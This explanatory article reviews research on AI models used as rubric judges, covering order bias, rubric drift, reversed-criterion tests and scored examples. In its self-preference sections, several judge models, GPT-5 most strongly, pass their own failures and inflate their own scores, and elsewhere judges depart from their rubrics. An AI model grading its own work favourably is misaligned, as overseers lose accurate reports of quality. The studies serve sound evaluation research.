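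On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first level listed 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B had the opposite bias, picking the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. Listing the best level first would therefore tend to raise GPT-OSS-20B's scores and lower Gemma-3-27B's.

Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference to the bias. Writing the levels as continuous prose instead of a list increased it by about a fifth, while adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels, so replacing a scale with a yes-or-no decision does not remove it.

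Averaging scores over several orders worked better, though it brought them closer to human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias. Three different orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Running a single order ten times gave only 8%, because the judges mostly gave the same scores each time. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

The order of the levels can also change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once by their scores under the usual order and once by their average scores over ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these differences may come from ties, because averaging can separate answers that had the same whole-number score. Even then, a developer who keeps only the top answer would keep a different one.

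### Top levels that allow no exceptions

Many rubrics describe the top level in absolute terms, such as "entirely accurate". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that human raters may apply such a level more generously than its wording allows. On a benchmark of long answers to everyday questions, the raters' combined grade was "entirely accurate" for 50 of 120 answers. Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation, gave that grade to 12 of the 118 answers it scored.

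Two ChatGPT answers show how judges can score more strictly than raters. One claimed that LED televisions create their images with light-emitting diodes, and the other that an SD card needs no power supply. In both cases, two of the three raters chose "entirely accurate" and the third chose "mostly accurate". Jev and three language models chose only "partially accurate", and the language models pointed out the false claim. Under the rubric's literal wording, the judges were right not to choose "entirely accurate". The raters may have missed the errors or taken "entirely accurate" to mean "no serious errors". A designer who wants that lenient standard should write it into the rubric.

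The wording may not be the main cause, however. Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, was given the same text and assigned the top level to 70 of 117 answers, more than the raters did. On a separate benchmark, neither Jev nor the language models ever used the top two levels for the complexity of a response, although level 4 had no absolute wording and the human labels put 10 of 90 responses there. Some judges may tend to give few high marks regardless of wording. Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory, and they did not test a reworded level.

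Vague words of quantity may cause similar trouble. For essays by learners of English, Jev and the language models were most accurate on cohesion, where the levels mention linking words and other features a reader can point to. They were least accurate on grammar, where the levels differ by words such as "throughout", "many" and "some". Both human raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, while Jev and all the language models gave it a 1, the level for errors "throughout". The line between "many" errors and errors "throughout" depends on what a typical learner's essay looks like. The raters may have learned that in training, but it was not in the rubric.

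### Telling the judge to be strict

A designer who finds a judge too generous may add an instruction to be strict or to check the evidence first. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) asked five judges to choose between two answers under three versions of a short rubric. The standard version asked for the better or correct answer. The strict version said that an answer with any material error, whether in fact or in following the instructions, should lose. The evidence-first version told the judge to check for both kinds of error before choosing. Each judge compared each of 619 pairs six times, once in each answer order under each version.

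One study treats a verdict as less reliable if it changes when the rubric's wording or the order of the answers changes. It combines this test with two measures of the judges' uncertainty and disagreement. On LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, the judges' majority verdict was wrong on 37.1% of pairs overall, but on only 23.8% of the half that this method rated safest. Unstable verdicts may therefore help show which pairs a person should check. But the study does not report how much each rubric instruction changed the verdicts, and the improvement may have come from the change in answer order or the other two measures. The result also does not show that stricter wording produces better verdicts.

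The strict version arguably also changes the criterion. Suppose one answer is thorough but contains a material error, while the other is correct but thin. The standard instruction leaves the judge to weigh thoroughness against the error, but the strict one rules out the thorough answer. If both answers contain a material error, the strict instruction does not specify which should win.

The evidence-first version changes the criterion less, but the judges had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their evidence before deciding. The instruction might have a larger effect if they could. The results also may not apply to scoring on a scale. When a judge compares two answers, a harsher standard applies to both and may leave the winner unchanged, but on a scale it can lower every score.

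### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

A judge can evaluate each criterion in a separate prompt or all of them in one. The main worry about evaluating them together is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920. A rater who is impressed by one quality, or by the work as a whole, tends to rate its other qualities more highly too. A judge that gives a web page full marks for design might then score its navigation higher than it otherwise would.

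Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge the same work with separate criteria and with the whole rubric, on about 5,000 combinations of a piece of work and a criterion. They mainly asked whether classifiers such as Jev could replace language models as judges, and they reached the same answer with either method. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels under both methods, on all seven of the test sets that mostly used graded levels. The language models also repeated Jev's most confident errors about equally often, 96.0% of the time with separate criteria and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Any halo effect did not change these broad patterns, but the comparison did not measure it directly.

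The whole-rubric method cost about 45% less for the OpenAI and Google models and 18% less for the DeepSeek model. Part of the difference for DeepSeek may have come from the service that handled the requests. Someone grading thousands of pieces of work might accept a modest halo effect to save that much.

When a prompt contains several criteria, their order can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of four criteria for news summaries and six for stories. A criterion's score depended significantly on its position in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest shift in a criterion's average was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. If that criterion were one of four with equal weight, the overall score would move by 0.20 points, enough to reverse a close result.

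These judges gave scores without explanation, which may have made them more sensitive to the order of the criteria. Asking about one criterion at a time avoids the problem. A designer who uses the whole rubric can average the scores from a few random orders.

### Refinements that pass the usual tests

Rubric designers often refine a criterion by clarifying a phrase or adding a detail. They usually then check the judge on a benchmark and adopt the new wording if it still does well. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) shows that this check can miss serious problems. Across several datasets and models, natural-looking edits that kept the criterion the same preserved the judge's benchmark performance but reduced its accuracy by up to 27.9% in a target domain, the kind of work it was meant to judge.

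The paper calls this rubric-induced preference drift. The judge's preferences shift in a consistent direction, so running the new rubric several times would not average the change away. The 27.9% figure is the largest loss, so it shows how severe drift can be but not how often ordinary editing causes it.

A benchmark average can hide such a shift because it combines many kinds of cases. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, of which 50 concern legal advice, and the judge is right on 80% of both the legal cases and the rest. After an edit to the rubric, it gets 26 of the legal cases right instead of 40. Its accuracy on legal advice falls from 80% to 52%, but its overall accuracy falls only to 78.6%. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so the overall decline looks like chance. If the edit also helps the judge on 14 other cases, the average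 does not change. A benchmark with no legal cases would not reveal the problem, however many other cases it had.

If developers train another model on preference labels from a judge whose preferences have drifted, that model learns the shifted preferences too. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that the bias persisted in the behaviour of models trained this way. Correcting the rubric afterwards would fix the judge's future verdicts but not undo what such a model had already learned.

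### Testing a change of wording

A designer can adapt the method of Kim and colleagues to any rubric. Suppose the designer has 200 finished web pages and wants to reword the criterion for originality. They score the pages twice with the old wording and once with the new. If the two old runs match on 184 pages and the new wording matches the first old run on 168, the rewording has reduced agreement by 8 percentage points beyond the judge's usual variation between runs. The designer should also check the direction of the changes. If 28 of the 32 changed scores went down, the new wording has probably made the judge harsher.

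It also helps to try two or three paraphrases of a criterion before using it. If they produce different verdicts, the criterion may need to give the judge something more specific to look for, such as the dollar figure that Nowicki and Bhat required in place of a general discussion of demand charges. A designer who instead keeps the paraphrase that best matches their own grades should test it on different work, because the wording may suit only the examples used to choose it.

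Each kind of work needs its own check, with enough cases to reveal a problem. With 50 legal cases and a judge that is right about 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 52% would stand out but a fall to 75% would not. The check should include the cases the judge will grade in practice, even if a standard benchmark leaves them out.

The designer should record every change to the rubric, including the order of the criteria, the order and labels of the levels, and the direction of the scale, along with the date and the exact version of the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their whole-rubric tests eight days after their one-criterion tests, using model names without version dates, and they could not rule out that a provider had updated a model in between. When the wording or the judge changes, the designer can rescore some old work to see whether the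 judge's standard has shifted.

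## Checking whether the judge applies the criteria

A judge can give consistent verdicts without applying its rubric. If it prefers long web pages, it will prefer them however the designer words the criterion for originality, so paraphrasing the criterion would not expose the problem. Agreement with human grades doesn't prove that a judge applies its rubric either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scorers blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Researchers need test cases in which applying the criteria would lead to different results from ignoring them.

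### Reversing a criterion

Suppose a criterion requires the swimming-pool page to give the opening hours, and its reverse requires the page not to give them. Any page meets exactly one of the two. A judge that reads the criterion should therefore change its verdict every time the designer swaps them. (Kim and colleagues reversed only the numbers on a scale, which should leave the verdict unchanged.)

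Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria from physicians. They took 1,000 conversations with answers by Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B reverse one criterion for each. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then decided whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. In a second test, they kept the criterion the same and had Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs.

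| | Criterion reversed, Gemma's answers | Criterion reversed, Llama's answers | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| Verdict changed the wrong way | – | – | 17.8% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% | 22.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |

The judge usually rejected both a criterion and its opposite, and almost never accepted both. Rejecting both would always be a mistake if the two were exact opposites, but a reversal written by a model may not be exact. If the criterion is "advises calling an ambulance" and its reversal is "advises against calling an ambulance", an answer that never mentions ambulances meets neither, and the judge is right to reject both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the pairs were reversed in meaning, but a pair like this one could pass that check. The low figures for reversed criteria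 may therefore make the judge look worse than it was.

The test with reversed answers is less open to this objection, and the judge still did badly. It passed about 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and about 40% of those meant to violate it. Its verdict changed in the expected direction in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%, which is not much better than the 25% each way expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Part of the problem may be that Mistral-7B, a small model, sometimes failed to write an answer that satisfied a physician's criterion.

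Bagaria and colleagues used a single judge with 7 billion parameters. They say that limited model capacity does not explain their result, but they had no stronger judge to compare it with. They also sampled the judge's replies with a fair amount of randomness and never repeated a verdict under identical conditions, so it is unclear how much of the result is noise.

A designer who runs this test should also run the judge again with the criteria unchanged. Suppose that 60 of 200 verdicts change when the criteria are reversed exactly, and 10 of 200 change when the criteria stay the same. A judge that ignored the reversal would change about 10 verdicts through noise. A judge that followed it, with the same amount of noise, would change about 190, because noise would undo about 10 of the expected changes. The observed 60 is (60 − 10) / (190 − 10), or 28%, of the way from ignoring the criteria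 to following them. Reading some of the 140 answers whose verdicts did not change would help show whether they could have failed both versions of the criteria.

### Guessing the verdict without seeing the answer

Bagaria and colleagues also tried to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer or the conversation. They trained a small classifier on tens of thousands of HealthBench criteria, each labelled with the judge's verdict on one generator's answer. On criteria it had not seen, its balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the generator. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met", so guessing scores 0.50. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always guessing the more common verdict is right 76% to 89% of the time. Classifiers also beat chance on a smaller set of about 2,500 criteria for research questions.

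Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable from the wording of the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. An answer is much more likely to address the patient's cough than to give the right dose for a child of a certain weight, and a classifier can learn that from the wording. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge decides before reading the answer. Words such as "fails" and "not" turned up more often in criteria that the judge marked "not met", but that verdict will often be correct for the HealthBench criteria that describe faults, because a decent answer avoids most faults.

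Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association, so they added the reversal tests. A more direct control would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts for the same answers. If it predicted those verdicts just as well, the criteria would simply differ in difficulty. The result would suggest that the model judge was reacting to the wording only if the classifier predicted the judge's verdicts better than the physicians'.

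### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criterion scores

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict of their own, without a formula that connects the two. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely the overall verdict follows from the scores, which they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. A judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then chose an overall winner, with five possible verdicts from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts to a five-point scale and fitted a regression:

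overall = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₅f₅ + error

Here f₁ to f₅ are the judge's own scores on the five criteria, and the regression finds the weights b that best reproduce its overall verdicts. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain:

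R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average verdict)

Suppose a judge gives two web pages identical criterion scores but overall verdicts of 2 and 3. It gives two better pages another identical set of scores but overall verdicts of 4 and 5. The best prediction from the criterion scores is 2.5 for the first two pages and 4.5 for the others. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The average verdict is 3.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. R² falls 0.2 short of 1 because the judge gave different verdicts to pages with identical criterion scores.

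In the real test, R² ranged from 0.10 to 0.74:

| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

The more complicated formula added only 2 to 4 percentage points. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges depart from their own rubric. However, the prompt instructed the judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the field at hand. A judge following this instruction might give more weight to safety for a medical question and to conciseness for a quick fact, and a regression with one set of weights for all 500 requests would leave that variation unexplained. The low figures do show that these verdicts follow no fixed formula, which is a problem for a designer who wanted one, but we can't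 tell from them how much of the unexplained variation came from considerations outside the rubric.

A high R² can also be misleading. If a judge forms an overall impression and then scores every criterion to match, the scores will predict the verdict perfectly. The judges in this study seem to have done something like this, since the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. This is a stronger form of the halo effect than Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison could reveal. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but mostly because it had little influence on the overall verdict.

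None of this is visible on a leaderboard. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess, and R² rose to 0.998 after the conversion. The ratings looked orderly because the conversion had smoothed away the inconsistencies in the verdicts.

A follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), attributes low adherence mainly to the benchmark's design rather than to haphazard failures of a particular judge. The benchmark may well be at fault, but the judges in the table all used the same rubric and their results still differ widely. All four models are also old by now.

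A designer can avoid the problem by having a program compute the overall score as a fixed weighted sum of the criterion scores. R² is then 1 by construction, so the designer only has to check whether the judge scored each criterion correctly.

### Taking the rubric away

If a judge reaches the same verdicts with and without a rubric, the rubric probably has little effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with medical questions that practising US physicians had asked. Eight current models, two each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, answered the questions and then judged all the answers without being told which model wrote which. Normally a judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, and then ranked the eight answers. For 100 of the questions,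 the judges also ranked the same answers on overall quality, with no criteria in the prompt.

The rankings with and without the rubric agreed on 91.5% of pairs of answers and had the same top answer 87.1% of the time. A ranking of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so on average between two and three pairs switched order. As a result, the complete rankings were identical in only 16.1% of cases. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the rubric only reshuffled answers of similar quality.

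The rubric had little chance to affect the rankings in this comparison, though. The instructions allowed a judge to depart from its own criterion scores when ranking, so it could fill in the scores and then rank the answers as it would have without them. The criteria were also broad questions, such as how factually accurate the answer is, which any judge of medical answers would presumably consider anyway. Each condition ran only once, so some of the changes may be noise. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study cannot show which set of rankings was better.

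Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) saw similar results with older models in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, which gave judges increasingly detailed instructions on eight datasets with human scores. The shortest prompt asked only for a rating of quality, the next named a criterion such as coherence, and the last, a full rubric, defined the criterion and described every score level. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, but the full rubric raised it only to 0.469. With the full rubric, Llama 3 8B's correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3-Medium's fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

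Murugadoss and colleagues also tried scoring texts without giving the model any instructions. They measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model, and treated more predictable texts as better. On news summaries, these scores had a correlation of 0.408 with the human scores, averaged over the models, compared with 0.376 for judges with the full rubric. A preference for predictable text can therefore look like competent grading, though this result doesn't show that the judges with rubrics relied on it.

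Extra detail in a judge's prompt can change its verdicts without changing its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while their accuracy rarely changed. A judge can become stricter without becoming more accurate if it rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A drop in leniency that large would matter a lot to a developer who uses a pass mark.

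### A study that seems to say the opposite

The title of Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, suggests otherwise. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times. They also graded a blank answer sheet and one with the official answers. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

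The choice of judge made little difference to the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Giving one writing model more reasoning effort raised its scores by up to 14.3 percentage points, while giving a judge more changed the scores it gave by no more than 0.6 points. The more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

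Lin removed parts of the grading instructions for 12 of the questions to see which parts the agreement between judges depended on. With the full instructions, the intraclass correlation between judges was 0.880. Without the criteria and score levels, but with the official answer still in the prompt, it was 0.888. Without the official answer as well, it fell to 0.628, and the average mark rose by 7.4 percentage points.

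Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. If a rubric is only a set of criteria with levels, then removing it made no measurable difference here either, and the judges needed the answer key. The experiment was small, with one grading of each answer under each condition. Only five of the twelve questions separated the writers clearly enough to show whether the criteria helped to tell good answers from bad. For three of the twelve, all essays or extended writing, the examining board had not published an official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with neither criteria nor an answer key. No human markers graded the answers, so the study establishes agreement between judges but not with an examiner.

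### When the criteria make a difference

A rubric helps most when it gives the judge information the judge would not have known or assumed. In Lin's experiment, judges without the answer key could still solve the mathematics question, and their scores separated the writers as well as they had with it. On questions whose answers they could check only against the key, the separation fell to about a third. A requirement for rest breaks on a walking tour gives a judge such information, while "How accurate is the response?" does not. This may be why human-written rubrics helped the judges on *RubricBench* so much more than the judges' own rubrics did.

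A rubric can give less new information to a stronger judge, which already knows more about what coherence or sound medical advice looks like. This may be why the full rubric helped Llama 3 8B and hardly helped GPT-4-Turbo. Stronger models can also be better at carrying out a check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned the tests for programming problems into yes-or-no criteria and asked judges whether a piece of code would pass each one. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and the small Gemma 3 4B only 46%. Given that gap, Qwen2.5-7B's failures on reversed criteria are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

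The kind of criterion matters as well. On Lin's essays, the six writers' average marks stayed within 4 percentage points of each other whether the judges had a rubric with 26 levels or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from ordinary prose, even with 26 levels described. Only human markers could settle this. Web design is closer to these essays than to a chemistry question with an official answer, so Lin's figures are weak support for a design rubric like Rajasekaran's.

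Agreement is easy when the answers differ greatly in quality. In the medical study, the judges put Claude Opus 5 first 69.3% of the time and usually put the two Qwen models near the bottom. A judge using any sensible standard, written or not, would rank many of those pairs correctly. The rubric mattered more among the answers in between. Judged benchmarks quickly become less able to distinguish systems as the systems become more similar. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) limited the comparison to ten current frontier models, differences between the systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four sets of questions.

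Agreement statistics can also fall when answers get similar marks. On Lin's six questions with little or no published guidance for markers, the intraclass correlation was 0.466, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 on the others. But the judges differed by 8.0 percentage points on average, about the same as the 8.5 and 9.2 points on questions with detailed rubrics. The coefficient was low because the answers got nearly the same marks, so the usual differences between judges were large by comparison.

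Removing the rubric is probably a better test when the designer chooses pairs in which the criteria and the judge's probable habits favor different winners. Suppose a town wants a plain page with the pool's opening hours at the top. One page could meet that description, and the other could be longer, more polished and vague about the hours. The judge may choose the polished page without the rubric but should choose the plain one when given it. If it doesn't, the criteria have failed to override its preference. An average over ordinary pairs could easily hide this failure.

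### Judges that favour their own answers

A preference for its own work is one habit that a rubric might be expected to restrain. The judge has to decide whether the work meets a stated criterion, and it should make no difference who wrote it. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a computer program can check. They looked only at criteria that an answer had really failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway:

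self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge wrongly passes 12 of 100 failures in its own answers and 8 of 100 in other models' answers, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models would have a ratio of 1.

On the programming problems, most of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had by far the highest, about 20, but this overstates the problem because GPT-5 made few errors overall, and the ratio between two small error rates can be very large. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two judges.

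These ratios need not reflect favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a programming problem while writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way while judging. Pombal and colleagues sorted the problems by how difficult they were for all the judges, and GPT-5's ratio remained high except in the easiest group. General difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the ratio, but a blind spot specific to GPT-5 still could. Whether the cause is favouritism or a blind spot, the judge misses the mistakes that its own model tends to make.

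A program can't check verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. Compared with how they scored other models, GPT-5 inflated its own scores by about 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by about 11. The two Llama 4 models showed no such preference. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was weaker for criteria about following instructions, which are usually easier to check.

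Ansari and colleagues tested whether a rubric reduces judges' preference for their own answers. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher in the list of eight with the rubric and 1.26 positions higher without it. The first figure comes from 620 questions and the second from 100, but there is no sign that the rubric helped. The preference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the writer of each answer made it slightly weaker, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than the name.

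Lin, by contrast, found no self-preference. Luna judges scored Sonnet's answers 1.2 percentage points higher than Luna's, and Sonnet judges scored them 0.3 points higher. The official answers may have left the judges little room for preference. With only two families of models, though, a small self-preference could be hard to separate from a real difference in quality.

Using judges from several model families can reduce self-preference. On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges showed less of it than the individual judges, though still some, and was at least as accurate. Pombal and colleagues also reduced the bias by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed, but that limits the rubric to criteria that are easy to agree on. In a loop like Rajasekaran's, where Claude graded pages made by Claude, adding a judge from another company would at least show whether the scores depend on the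 same model family making and grading the pages.

### Requiring evidence for each verdict

Requiring a judge to quote the passage behind each verdict makes it harder for the judge to grade by general impression. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a three-stage scoring method based on this idea that does not change the judge's parameters.

First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules for what counts as evidence. The program then locks the checklist, so the judge uses the same one for every piece of work in the task. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites the evidence. Where possible, the program checks the citation against the text. It adds up the marks for each quality and divides the total by the maximum. An essay that gets 2, 2,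 1 and 1 on four items about organization has 6 of 8 marks, or 0.75, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the last stage, a regression fitted to 200 human-scored essays or summaries converts the judge's marks into predictions of human scores. The judge never sees the 200 human scores, whereas it would see scores if scored examples were included in its prompt.

With GPT-4o judging student essays, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with the human scores, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods. (Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.) With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.68 and 0.42. RULERS did less well on summaries, where a simpler checklist method did better with the Llama judges.

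The other four methods in this comparison did not adjust their scores to match human scores, which could account for much of the difference. Hong and colleagues report that further tests rule out the adjustment as the only cause. The adjustment also has a side effect that a designer may not want. The regression sets how much each quality counts, so the final score reflects the weights implied by the human graders rather than those in the rubric.

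The evidence rule is more useful for checking whether the judge applied the criteria, because a person can read the quotation and disagree. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the essay, but not that it is a good example of a clear argument. Criteria about omissions are even harder to check because there is no sentence to quote. If a medical answer fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, someone has to read the whole answer to check the verdict.

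## Calibrating the judge with scored examples

A designer can write that originality matters without specifying how original a page must be to earn an 8. Scored examples give the judge finished work to compare against.

Suppose the designer of the swimming-pool page puts an earlier draft in the judge's prompt, with a score of 4 out of 10 for originality and the comment "hand-drawn icons, but the layout is a stock template". The score shows the judge how strictly to score, because a similar page should also get about a 4. The comment shows that originality is mainly about layout and that new icons don't make up for a familiar layout. The score also partly reflects the designer's taste, since another designer might have liked the icons enough to give the same draft a 7.

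The judge can't reliably tell which features of an example affected its score. If the draft also had a dark background, the judge might treat that as part of the reason for the low score. A written breakdown, like those Rajasekaran attached to his examples, narrows the possibilities, and several varied examples narrow them further, but some ambiguity remains because every example has features that its scorer never considered.

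### What "calibration" can mean

Rajasekaran said his examples aligned the judge with his preferences and reduced drift. People use "calibration" for both of these separate results and for at least two others.

| Result | How a designer could measure it |
|---|---|
| Less noise | Score the same page several times and compare the scores |
| Less drift | Have the judge rescore a page from round 1 during round 10 |
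| Closer agreement with the scorer | Compare the judge with the person who scored the examples, using other pages |
| Closer agreement with independent readers | Compare the judge with people who had no part in the rubric or the examples |

Any of these can improve without the others. A judge that gives every page a 7 has no noise or drift, but its scores don't show which page is better. A judge that has learned the designer's dislike of stock photographs will agree more with the designer and perhaps less with visitors, who may not mind them. In one essay-editing loop, the judge diverged from human readers even though its rubric included scored sample essays.

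### An example with the judge's own score

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested examples on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question has one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. It got a question right only if it scored the correct answer above the other three, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

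In some conditions, the prompt also included a scored answer to a different question. GPT-5.4 itself assigned the score, so the example could not introduce a designer's preferences.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad answer | 72.8% | 81.5% |
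| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one run, accuracy was slightly higher with every kind of example than with no example. But each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. An example from another category, such as a safety question in a prompt about mathematics, helped as much as a good answer from the same category. The examples therefore probably did little to show the judge how to assess a particular kind of question.

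Lail and Markham suggest that an example steadies the judge's use of the scale. Averaging eight runs also steadies it, and adding examples to those runs brought no further improvement. Averaging was much more effective than adding an example, with two runs and no example giving 77.3%, compared with 73.8% for the best example in a single run. Averaging also reduces ties, which occurred on 20.4% of questions with one run and 4.5% with eight.

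This experiment could not detect whether an example raised or lowered scores overall, which would matter to a designer who uses a pass mark. All four answers to a question shared the same example, so an example that raised every score by a point would not have changed the winner.

A one-sentence criterion for each category had a more lasting effect than the examples. The mathematics criterion was an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. With eight runs, the criteria raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%, but adding a bad example lowered it to 82.6%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the criteria raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.5%, and adding the example brought it back to 79.2%. The margins of error overlap, so this is only a hint that an example can weaken the effect of a criterion.

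### Examples with other people's grades

Designers usually include scored examples to bring the judge's grades closer to a person's. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on their set of chemistry exam answers, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. They gave Gemini-3-Flash five graded answers from a separate training set, with a balance of "met" and "not met" verdicts. A judge shown four "met" verdicts out of five might otherwise favor "met" when grading new answers.

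With the scored examples, the judge's accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. It corrected 54 of its earlier mistakes and made 32 new ones. Some of those 86 verdicts would presumably have changed in a second run without examples. Several decisions also concern the same student's answer, so Rao and Callison-Burch describe the gain on their test without claiming it is statistically significant.

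By comparison, a much smaller language model that Sonkar and colleagues trained on the graders' marks in 2024 reached 86.8%. The marks evidently contained much more information about how these graders read their criteria than Gemini picked up from five examples.

Scored examples had mixed effects on judges' accuracy on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Rao and Callison-Burch reserved 20 conversations for examples and tested three judges on the other 80. Removing the three examples from the prompt lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.6 for Gemini-3-Flash, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. These changes amount to about 13, 3 and 10 of 480 decisions, and each condition ran only once. A language model wrote both the conversations and their reference labels, so even a clear gain would not have shown closer agreement with people.

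Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, found larger gains with four small models judging regulatory compliance. The test set had 49 annotated cases, nine or ten for each of five criteria, and the judges answered four yes-or-no questions about each case. One question under transparency was whether the response distinguished established facts from assumptions. Dussert then added five annotated examples per criterion to the prompt and could evaluate 44 cases.

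| Judge | Change in agreement with the annotations |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.2 points |

With the scored examples, Qwen's agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and fell by 30 points on human oversight. A designer who looked only at overall agreement would miss these changes and conclude that the examples had done nothing. However, Dussert estimates that the margin of error for a single criterion may be close to 30 points in either direction, so chance may explain much of both changes.

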